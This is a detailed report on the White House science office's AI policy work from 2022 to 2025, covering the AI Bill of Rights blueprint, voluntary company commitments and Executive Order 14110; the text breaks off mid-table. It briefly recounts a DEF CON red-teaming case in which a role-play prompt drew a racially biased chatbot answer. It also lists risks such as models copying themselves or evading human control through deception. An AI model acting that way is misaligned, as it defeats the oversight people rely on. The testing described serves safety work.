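# The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under Arati Prabhakar, 2022 to 2025: its work on AI

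## The office and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 to spring 2023

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology and coordinates federal agencies' work in those fields. Arati Prabhakar, an engineer and applied physicist, directed it under President Joe Biden from 3 October 2022 until the change of government on 20 January 2025. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT eight weeks after she started, and artificial intelligence (AI) took up much of her first year. The office's AI work under her began with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of the protections that the public should have, and later included promises from AI companies and a long executive order.

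### What the office can and cannot do

Congress set up the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president, lead the coordination of science and technology policy across agencies, and help the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) review federal research spending each year. Its duties do not include regulating companies. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the first AI document OSTP published under Prabhakar, lists the office's duties at the front.

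In *Biden's top tech adviser says AI is a 'today problem'* (2024), an interview with the technology site The Verge, Prabhakar called her post "a staff job to the president first and foremost". She had about 140 people, almost all on loan from other parts of government and a few from nonprofits or universities, and what she called "a very tiny budget". She said she did not get to fund research projects or tell people to stop things. But few people had as much power to get the president's attention on science and technology, according to E&E News' *Her job*.

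OSTP cannot issue binding rules on AI. OMB, also a White House office, sets rules that agencies must follow, including rules in 2024 for their own use of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes measurement methods and technical standards, and its guide to AI risk is voluntary. Regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce statutes against companies. OSTP can try to persuade these bodies but cannot give them orders.

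Prabhakar described to The Verge several ways for a policy to take effect. Agencies can act under existing laws and budgets. The president can issue an executive order, a written instruction to agencies that also rests on existing law, and a later president can revoke it. The White House can also work with Congress on legislation, which can give agencies new powers and which no president can cancel alone. A guidance paper from OSTP carries less force than any of these.

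According to her White House biography, Prabhakar became director of NIST in 1993, spent 15 years in Silicon Valley as a company executive and venture capitalist, and ran DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, from 2012 to 2017. Her predecessor at OSTP, the geneticist Eric Lander, had left earlier in 2022 over a toxic workplace culture. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and deputy director, then led the office for several months, and Prabhakar credited her with handing over "a very healthy organization".

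### A document that Nelson's team wrote

OSTP published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022, the day after Prabhakar took office. Nelson had been acting director until that week, as the Washington Post's newsletter *The Technology 202* (2022) reported, and she and her staff had produced the Blueprint. She signed the office's announcement with Sorelle Friedler, assistant director for data and democracy, and Ami Fields-Meyer, chief of staff of the science and society division, which Nelson headed. Prabhakar spoke at the launch, according to Federal News Network's *White House AI ‘Bill of Rights’ sets higher bar for agencies*. After that, she mainly defended the text she had inherited.

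The project had begun in October 2021. Over the following year Nelson's staff held six public panels with partner organisations, ran two listening sessions that drew more than 300 people, and met civil-rights groups and companies including Google, Microsoft and Meta. They also issued one request for information, on biometric technologies such as face recognition, and received 130 responses.

The result runs to 73 pages. It opens with five protections:

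- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before use and monitor it afterwards, and should be prepared not to deploy it.
- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination.** Automated systems should not treat people unjustifiably worse because of race, sex, age, disability or another characteristic that the law protects.
- **Data privacy.** Systems should collect only the data that the specific context strictly requires, and people should have a say in its use.
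- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put a problem right.

A technical companion of about 40 pages then turns each protection into practices. The Blueprint applies a two-part test, covering automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources and services. It uses this test instead of a definition of AI, on the reasoning that definitions date quickly and simpler software can do the same harm.

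### The case of a hiring tool

Hiring software meets both parts of that test. OSTP described one hiring tool that had learned the features of a company's mostly male workforce and marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Suppose a developer sets out to build a program that ranks job applicants and follows the Blueprint from the start.

The developer first consults the people the tool will affect, along with experts in employment and civil rights, and records their concerns. The training data should represent the community where the employer hires. Each item of data needs a justification beyond a historical link to the outcome, so a trait is not relevant merely because past recruits shared it.

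The developer next looks for proxies, attributes that stand in for a protected characteristic, by testing for correlation between demographic information and the attributes in the data. If an attribute is a proxy, as "women's" plainly would be, the developer should remove it. At a minimum, the tool must not give a proxy undue weight, and someone must watch the results closely.

The developer should test the tool in conditions close to those of real use, and the tool should perform at least as well as the employer's existing recruiters. The developer compares results across groups using several measures, including calibration, which is whether a given score means the same thing for one group as for another. The demographic data for these checks stays separate from the data the tool uses to rank people. If several models would do the job, the developer picks the one with the least adverse impact.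 If a disparity remains, the employer either documents it and justifies continued use, or reconsiders using the tool. OSTP set no numerical threshold, so a developer would still have to decide how large a gap is too large.

Applicants learn in advance that a program will rank them, who designed each of its components and who is using it. A rejected applicant receives an explanation with the decision or soon after. Applicants can ask for a human-run process where appropriate, and a person considers any high-risk decision before it takes effect. If a reviewer overrules the program, the employer must apply the new decision throughout the system and undo the effects of the old one. The developer or employer reports on all this, publicly whenever possible, and gives outside evaluators access to the system.

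This list is demanding, and most of it is concrete enough for an engineering team to act on, but all of it is optional. The Blueprint uses "should" throughout and qualifies some of the most expensive items, such as the human alternative.

### The agencies' promises

The agencies that OSTP had brought along did have legal powers, which made their announcements on the same day potentially more important than the Blueprint. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) mixed finished work with promises. The main items were these:

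| Agency | Action | State on 4 October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor Department | Paper on what the Blueprint means for workers; more enforcement of the duty to report surveillance of union organising | Paper out; enforcement increasing |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and Justice Department | Guidance on hiring algorithms and disability law | Out since May 2022 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Possible rules on commercial surveillance and algorithmic discrimination | Under study |
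| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Confirmation that lenders must explain a refusal of credit even when they rely on a complex algorithm | Done |
| Education Department | Recommendations on AI in teaching and learning | Due by early 2023 |
| Health and Human Services Department | Ban on discrimination by clinical algorithms; review of health algorithms and racial disparities | Rule proposed; review due by late 2022 |
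| Housing and Urban Development Department | Guidance on tenant-screening algorithms | Promised, without a date |
| Mortgage regulators | Non-discrimination standard for automated home valuations | Promised as part of a coming proposed rule |
| Energy Department | Principles for responsible AI | Due in fall 2022 |
| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework | In development |
| Administration as a whole | New policy on how agencies buy and use AI | Promised, without a date |

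The Education Department published its recommendations in May 2023, a little late. NIST finished its framework on 26 January 2023, but Congress had ordered that work in 2020, before the Blueprint existed.

The extent of the Blueprint's influence on federal departments is doubtful. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched the public records of all 15 departments from the Blueprint's first year. Only Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs mentioned it by name. Twelve departments did work that matched at least one of the five protections, but much of that work had started earlier or had another cause. The Treasury, for example, appointed a responsible AI official in December 2022 to comply with a 2020 executive order, which, unlike the Blueprint, was binding on agencies.

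The study probably understates the Blueprint's influence somewhat, because officials could use the document without citing it and Lage and colleagues did not systematically cover the independent agencies. That omission matters because three independent agencies, the EEOC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, were among the four bodies that issued a joint statement against discriminatory automated systems in April 2023, but nothing in the record ties that statement to the Blueprint.

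### Objections from civil-liberties groups and business

Most civil-rights organisations welcomed the document but had reservations about what would follow. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2022) hoped it would push developers to look for less discriminatory ways to screen tenants and score borrowers. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called it a significant step but said the administration now had to put the principles into practice, including in the government's own systems (EPIC, *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document*, 2022). Experts quoted in Popular Science's *The White House’s new ‘AI Bill of Rights’* warned that little would come of it without legislation.

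OSTP had already conceded the legal point in a disclaimer on the Blueprint's second page, which describes the document as non-binding and not a statement of US government policy. Nelson and colleagues responded to the practical concern by calling the agency actions "only a down payment" on a long process. OSTP could offer little more because it had little power to compel action, and the first year's record suggests that the critics' doubts were justified.

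Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and justice, complained more sharply that the same disclaimer seemed to put police and national-security agencies under softer rules, as The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* reported. OSTP explained in the text that notice can expose sources and methods, so police may need to adjust or withhold it, and that courts and existing privacy rules still apply to them. Upturn still had a point. OSTP listed predictive policing and real-time face recognition among the systems that the Blueprint should cover, but wrote in the disclaimer that the principles limit no lawful activity of law enforcement, so a police department could disregard the whole document and remain consistent with it.

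Business had different objections. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) wrote to Prabhakar on 17 October that the process had lacked openness and that the only formal request for information had concerned biometrics. It also argued that the definition of an automated system was far too broad, that OSTP had confused data privacy with AI, and that outside audits made no sense while auditors had no agreed standards.

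The Chamber was right that OSTP never put a draft of the Blueprint out for public comment, as NIST did with its framework. But the Chamber did have access to OSTP, which lists the Chamber's technology centre among those who answered the biometrics request and the Chamber itself among the groups that met OSTP staff. On audits, the Chamber's letter quoted the call for "unfiltered access to the full system" but left out the condition that access must respect privacy, security and intellectual property law. Its point about standards was stronger, and OSTP partly agreed, presenting its expectations as a starting point for technical standards that others had yet to write.

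### The dispute over NIST's framework

The objection with the most political weight came from Congress. Frank Lucas and James Comer, the Republican chairmen of the House science and oversight committees, wrote to Prabhakar on 19 January 2023, after a call between their staff and OSTP the month before. They asked 17 questions and requested answers by 31 January, MeriTalk reported. The chairmen argued that Congress had ordered a single national guide to AI risk from NIST, and that OSTP had then published a second one that conflicted with it on the definition of AI and on what makes a system trustworthy. They also contrasted OSTP's consultation with NIST's workshops and successive public drafts.

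Some in industry shared the concern. Nicole Foster, who led AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, told the news site FedScoop that the Blueprint and NIST's framework did not "even define things the same way". She doubted this mattered much while both were voluntary, but thought it would matter a great deal once definitions carried legal liability. Another expert, unnamed in FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework* (2023), complained that OSTP had failed to separate the duties of companies that build AI systems from those of companies that use them. Nelson replied at the launch of NIST's framework that the two documents were complementary, and that NIST had been "at the table" while her team wrote the Blueprint.

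Prabhakar replied to the two chairmen in writing, probably in the spring. "These documents are not contradictory," she wrote, according to FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin* (2023). She argued that the Blueprint did not adopt a definition of AI and dealt with the broader set of automated systems. She added that both documents called for protecting intellectual property when outsiders examine a system.

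On the definition, her answer holds up. OSTP defined an automated system as any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, aid decisions, collect data or otherwise interact with people. NIST defined an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that humans set. These are definitions of different things, so they cannot contradict each other. (FedScoop's January report had added to the muddle by printing OSTP's term as "autonomous systems".)

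The Blueprint's scope is broader than NIST's only in some respects, because the second part of OSTP's test narrows it. A web form that gathers job applicants' health details is not AI under NIST's definition because it makes no predictions, but the Blueprint covers it because it collects sensitive data. A model that predicts when a bottling machine needs oil is AI under NIST's definition, but the Blueprint does not cover it because it affects nobody's rights. A program that ranks job applicants falls under both, so its developer had two federal guides to read. Lucas and Comer were right to complain about this duplication but wrong to call it a contradiction.

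Prabhakar also described the Blueprint's position on intellectual property accurately, though that position went further than many companies would have liked. In sensitive fields such as employment and health, OSTP asked developers to consider limited waivers of confidentiality, including for trade secrets, and to allow access to source code in legal proceedings under suitable protection.

### The Blueprint's standing today

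The Blueprint was never government policy and binds no agency or company, so no later president had to revoke it. It remains on the archived website of the Biden White House. NIST's framework has stayed in use longer, but the present administration wants to rewrite it. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, Prabhakar's successor at OSTP, welcomed an instruction to NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). He told lawmakers that he wanted the agency to concentrate on the science of measurement.

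## ChatGPT in the Oval Office and the company commitments, 2023

In the spring of 2023, while Prabhakar was still defending the Blueprint to House Republicans, AI became a priority for President Biden and his senior aides. She helped by showing him ChatGPT in the Oval Office. She later described the session to Steven Levy of WIRED, in an interview that the newsletter Ben's Bites reproduced. Her team chose a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware because Biden had joked about it when he gave Bruce Springsteen the National Medal of Arts. They asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader, write a legal brief, and then turn the case into a song in Springsteen's style. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog Commander behind the president's desk. By her account, Biden said, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that."

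Levy dated the session to March 2023, but Diamond's CNN report from that June, *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, put it in early April. April is perhaps the safer date, because Diamond was writing within about three months of the event and Levy about a year after it.

The two accounts also differ on how much the demonstration mattered. Levy presented it as the first step toward the 2023 order. Diamond reported that West Wing staff had known for weeks that AI should be a top priority, and that Biden reminded them of it at the end of the meeting, which also covered cybersecurity and jobs. Prabhakar claimed only that the main thing that changed in that period was the president's "sense of urgency". After the Blueprint, some outside advisers had worried that the White House was paying too little attention to AI, and one member of the National AI Advisory Committee told CNN that ChatGPT had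 been a "wake-up call".

### The April and May meetings

On 4 April Biden discussed AI with the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), the panel of outside experts that Prabhakar co-chaired. In *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, Biden (2023) said technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe "before making them public". When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, Biden answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

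On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Prabhakar had written in the invitation that they would discuss how Americans could benefit from AI while being safe from its harms, according to Tech Newsday's *White House schedules meeting with top AI CEOs*. The White House (2023) listed her among ten officials who attended, and Biden dropped by. They discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to test whether those systems are safe and effective, and how to protect them from attackers.

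The only promise from the chief executives in the official summary was to keep talking to the government. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Politico's profile of the deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, reports that officials also told them to return in a month with ideas for the rules that should govern their industry.

On the eve of the meeting, reporters asked the official briefing them whether the administration trusted these companies to check their own products, given the history of social media. The official did not say yes or no, but said the meeting was partly meant for "a conversation about how they're going to fulfill those pledges", according to the transcript in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023).

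### Reed and Zients take charge

Prabhakar took part in the work that followed but did not run it. Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, asked Reed to develop the administration's AI strategy. Reed chaired a meeting devoted to AI, scheduled three times a week in the White House's Roosevelt Room. Politico named Prabhakar as a regular attendee, along with national security adviser Jake Sullivan, National Economic Council director Lael Brainard, and head of legislative affairs Shuwanza Goff. Diamond reported that the group met two to three times a week and that the chief of staff's office was steering the effort.

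Reed had worked on technology policy for years, including at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of media, and had helped draft California's 2018 privacy law. OSTP was already used to working under him on AI before Prabhakar arrived, because Alondra Nelson had reported to him while she ran the office and had written the Blueprint under his guidance.

Zients pushed for speed. He became chief of staff in February 2023, as interest in ChatGPT was surging, and one senior official described him to CNN as an "accelerator". "You've got to measure time in weeks," he told Diamond. Staff began listing existing regulations that could apply to AI to see where new ones were necessary.

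### What OSTP itself issued

That spring, OSTP itself produced a research plan and two requests for public comment. The first request, on 3 May, was about software employers use to watch and manage workers. *Request for Information; Automated Worker Surveillance and Management* (2023), published in the Federal Register, gives examples from press reports, such as call-centre staff whose calls are analysed by computer for emotional state, and lawyers whose cameras track whether they are looking at the screen. OSTP asked workers, among other things, whether their employer had used such tools during a union drive. Employers and software vendors got separate questions. The request followed up the Blueprint's statement that people should be free from "unchecked surveillance". The White House also held a listening session with workers on 23 May.

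OSTP also announced the other two documents that day, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023). One was a second request for comment, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It contained 29 questions, on subjects from national security to greenhouse gases, and the answers were to inform a National AI Strategy. One question was whether the government should borrow ideas such as registration, certification or licensing from other industries.

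Comments on that request closed on 7 July, two weeks before the companies made their promises at the White House. Zients had said in early June that officials and companies were already working on those promises, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023), so the public comments probably had little influence on the promises.

The other document was the first update of the federal plan for AI research since 2019. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) kept the eight existing strategies and added a ninth on international collaboration. The existing strategies include long-term research, safety and security, shared datasets, and standards for measuring AI systems. The update took account of generative AI, which produces text or images, but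 the basic plan changed little.

OSTP released the plan, and Prabhakar chaired the interagency committee responsible for it. The writing team's 27 members came from elsewhere in government, ten of them from NIST. The plan sets priorities for federal research money, but the agencies spend it.

### The red-teaming event at DEF CON

In August 2023, OSTP contributed to a public test of chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Participants red-teamed the chatbots, which means they tried to make the systems fail or cause harm so that the developers could fix the flaws.

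Shivaram (2023), in *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers*, described how one participant, Kelsey Davis, tested a chatbot for racial bias. She first asked it to define blackface and say whether it was good or bad, and it answered appropriately. But when Davis, who is Black, posed as a white teenager who wanted to persuade her parents to let her attend a historically Black college, the chatbot suggested telling them that she could run fast and dance well. Davis submitted the exchange as a finding for the company to review.

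The organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 165,000 messages, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models.

Three groups, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, organised the test with their partners. Alan Mislove, then OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy, explained in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that OSTP gave them technical help with designing the challenge. Prabhakar went to Las Vegas and tried it. In their report, in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, the organisers thanked OSTP for its sponsorship and described the exercise as a way of putting the Blueprint into practice, though few people had testing chatbots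 in mind when Nelson's team wrote it.

### The eight commitments

On 21 July 2023 Biden hosted seven companies at the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House's full text of the commitments, groups them under safety, security and trust. It does not explain how anyone would verify them, so the last column below lists what an outsider could realistically do to check them.

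| Commitment | What the company must do | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | |
| 1. Testing | Red-team major new models, with help from independent experts. Cover biological, chemical and radiological dangers, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying, and bias | Read the published results and see whether they cover each risk and describe outside testing |
| 2. Sharing information | Join or create a forum for safety standards, and work towards sharing information on dangers and attempts to defeat safeguards | Confirm membership of a forum; what members tell each other is mostly private |
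| **Security** | | |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Restrict access to staff who need it, store the weights securely, and run a programme to detect insider threats | Look for a published security policy; only an inspector with inside access could confirm that staff follow it |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws in AI systems | Read the terms of the scheme and submit a flaw |
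| **Trust** | | |
| 5. Marking AI content | Add a watermark or a record of origin to AI-made audio and images, and offer a tool that recognises the company's own output | Generate a sample and run it through the tool |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish a report on each significant new model, with its abilities, limits, suitable uses, safety tests and effects on fairness | Match the list of releases against the list of reports |
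| 7. Research on social risks | Strengthen trust and safety teams, advance research on safety and privacy, and protect children | Look for teams and published research; the text sets no minimum |
| 8. Work on major problems | Support AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, train students and workers, and help citizens understand AI | Look for projects and courses; again there is no minimum |

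The weights in the third commitment are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards, so the promise to protect them is among the most important on the list. It is also one of the hardest to check from outside. The fifth commitment does not cover written text, although it was ChatGPT, a text generator, that had alarmed officials in Washington.

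The scope was narrow too. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and every other model already released, so products on the market were exempt. The text included no test for deciding which of two models was more powerful.

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, when Zients and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo hosted them. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

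The White House changed the scope of the commitments for the September group to models more powerful than each company's own best model (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The change was sensible because a company that never reached the frontier would have had very few obligations under the July wording.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments did not depend on the 2023 order, so its later revocation did not undo them.

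### Who wrote them

Politico reported that Reed's office "cobbled together" a document with the companies on what they might agree to. The White House's announcements do not name a drafter. Prabhakar's known role was to help convene the May meeting, attend it, and sit in on Reed's regular sessions while his office negotiated. Her staff also helped design the DEF CON test, an early example of the outside testing that the first commitment requires. *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), an Associated Press profile published in Fortune, described her as helping to guide the American approach. That is a fair description of her influence, but it is not evidence that she or her staff wrote any of the commitments.

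The contents do not settle the question either. Both the Blueprint and the commitments include testing before release and attention to bias and privacy. But the commitments leave out the Blueprint's provisions on explanation and human alternatives. They cover the most powerful generative models, and dangers such as weapons development and models copying themselves, which were not the Blueprint's main focus.

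### The charge that they were toothless

Politico reported that some critics called the commitments toothless, and that officials replied that this was what had been possible in a month. The text contained no penalties, deadlines or inspector. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, noted that some promises called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, told them that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Reed had been Steyer's adviser and had written an essay with him attacking Silicon Valley's conduct.

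Zients promised in an interview to use "every lever that we have in the federal government to enforce these commitments", but added that legislation was necessary, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). Reed told Axios, in *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), that government was "going to have to do a lot more". The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, with an executive order to come next.

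Others objected to who had taken part in the negotiations. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that companies with money at stake should join the discussion but not lead it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, expected established firms to shape the rules to their advantage while newcomers had no say. The White House met with unions and civil-rights leaders, but those groups did not negotiate the text.

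Withers (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, welcomed the commitments' emphasis on outside testing because there was no straightforward way to discover everything dangerous a new model could do. He cited a system built on GPT-4 that could plan and carry out chemistry experiments, some involving chemical weapons.

The officials' defence is partly reasonable. The White House could not impose penalties by agreement, and Congress was not about to pass a law that summer. But officials had eleven weeks between the May meeting and the announcement, so lack of time does not explain why the commitments set no deadline for the companies to report publicly on their progress, which would have required no new legal power.

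### How far the companies complied

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and applied them to all sixteen companies. A company scored a point only if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 cases and agreed on about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

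The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the gap arose because the promises suited the first group's business better.

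The companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored nothing on it, and none met all three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The lower figure matches the company scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two indicators each and two other companies met one each, for a total of eight points out of a possible 48.

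Schemes for outsiders to report flaws also scored poorly, at 34%. This is harder to excuse, because a company gains nothing by hiding a bounty from the people it wants to attract. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

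The highest average, 92% for marking AI-made content, is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got the points automatically. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which is only a rough guide to what they did. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish reports, and a company with excellent security might have good reason not to disclose the details. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

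A larger problem is that nobody recorded what the companies were doing before July 2023, so the scores can't be used to tell which practices the commitments caused. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, for instance, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic might well have red-teamed their new models without any promise to Biden.

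## Executive Order 14110: drafting, content and execution, 2023 to 2024

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, just over three months after the first seven companies made their voluntary commitments. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks for the first year. Unlike the commitments, it also imposed a legal duty on companies building the most powerful models.

### Who wrote the order

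Reed led the work, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. He had to reconcile White House staffs with different worries. National security officials were preoccupied with Chinese and Russian military uses of AI, while economic officials feared that if Washington made rules, other countries would follow with their own and smother American companies.

The cabinet became involved over the summer. At one meeting, members tried ChatGPT, and one asked it to make a bioweapon, which it could not do. Biden gave departments questions to study, such as how to classify the power of new models and how patent law applies to their output. On 26 October he went through the order with his aides for 70 minutes instead of the planned 30, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023).

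Former President Barack Obama advised the White House on the order from outside the administration. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) reported that he discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June, met AI executives and researchers, and talked to congressional leaders about regulation. NBC News, as relayed by TheBlaze, said his White House contacts were Zients, Reed and Sullivan. Zients called his advice "critical". But most of this information came from aides to the two presidents, and neither report identified a provision that Obama had suggested.

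Accounts of Prabhakar's role in the order differ. TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), from the magazine's list of influential people in AI, suggested that the order might not have happened without her, because she had shown Biden ChatGPT six months earlier. Levy, in the WIRED interview reproduced by Ben's Bites, wrote more cautiously that she "helped to push out" the order. Politico mentioned her only as a regular attendee at Reed's meetings. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* credited Reed with leading the effort behind both the commitments and the order, but the organization was announcing his appointment and had reason to praise him.

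Politico's version fits the evidence best. TIME's claim rests on the Oval Office demonstration, but AI was already a West Wing priority by then. The order also gave the main coordinating jobs to the deputy chief of staff for policy, a post Reed held. But Prabhakar had some part in the design. She told Levy that "we deliberately took the approach" of covering many kinds of risk, which made the order very long, at about 20,000 words.

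TIME's statement that Prabhakar's work "really started" once the order was out is better supported. Karen Kornbluh led the order's implementation as principal deputy US chief technology officer, a post within OSTP, according to her Silicon Flatirons biography, *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*.

### The eight principles

The text, published as the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), opens with eight principles that agencies had to follow as far as the law allowed:

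1. AI must be safe and secure, which requires testing before use, monitoring afterwards and ways to label AI-made content.
2. The government should promote innovation and competition, and attract skilled people from abroad.
3. AI should support workers, who should have a say in how employers use it.
4. AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.
5. Consumer protection law applies to AI as it does to anything else.
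6. The government must protect privacy and civil liberties.
7. The government must manage the risks of its own AI and hire people who understand it.
8. The United States should lead abroad, including by working with competitors on safety.

The order's definition of an agency excludes independent regulators, so Biden could only encourage bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to use their powers. Yet these bodies enforce much of the law behind the fourth and fifth principles.

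### The duty to report on powerful models

The strongest provision told the Commerce Department to require reports, within 90 days, from companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model or intended to. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, and works in a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

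- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception

A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

This definition depends on what a model can do, which nobody knows for certain before training it. The order therefore set a temporary test based on computing power, which a company can estimate in advance, and left Commerce to refine it. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the machines were in one data centre, had very fast connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

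A cluster exactly at that limit, running at full theoretical speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, though real training runs are slower. The order was far stricter about biology, and the same cluster would reach the biological threshold in 17 minutes.

Developers had to report, on a continuing basis:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
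- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done to reduce the dangers

Owners of clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order did not let the government block a model's release. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report only the results of tests they had already chosen to run. The reporting requirement still filled a gap in the voluntary commitments by giving officials a description of how each company secured its model weights.

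Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. By October 2024 companies had reported test results, training plans and large computing clusters, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it never finalised the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

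Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A developer with a more efficient training method could build a model below the threshold that is as capable as one above it. A June 2026 order from Trump uses capability as the measure instead. It directs officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber skills and to decide when a model should count as a "covered frontier model", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Officials can test a model only once it exists, whereas under the 2023 threshold companies had to report their plans before training began.

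### OSTP's tasks

The order gives OSTP or its director a part in 17 pieces of work. The dates below count from the day Biden signed.

| Section | Task | OSTP's part | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4(a)(i) | Evaluate how AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction | Advises Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 |
| 4.4(a)(ii) | Commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | Advises Defense; receives the study | 27 February 2024 (contract) |
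| 4.4(b)(i) | Framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | **Leads** | 27 April 2024 |
| 4.4(b)(ii) | Start work with industry on screening standards | Coordinates with NIST | 27 April 2024 |
| 4.4(b)(iii) | Review agencies' new funding conditions on screening | **Leads jointly** with the national security adviser | 180 days after the framework for the conditions |
| 4.4(b)(iv) | Test how well screening works | Receives Homeland Security's reports | Yearly |
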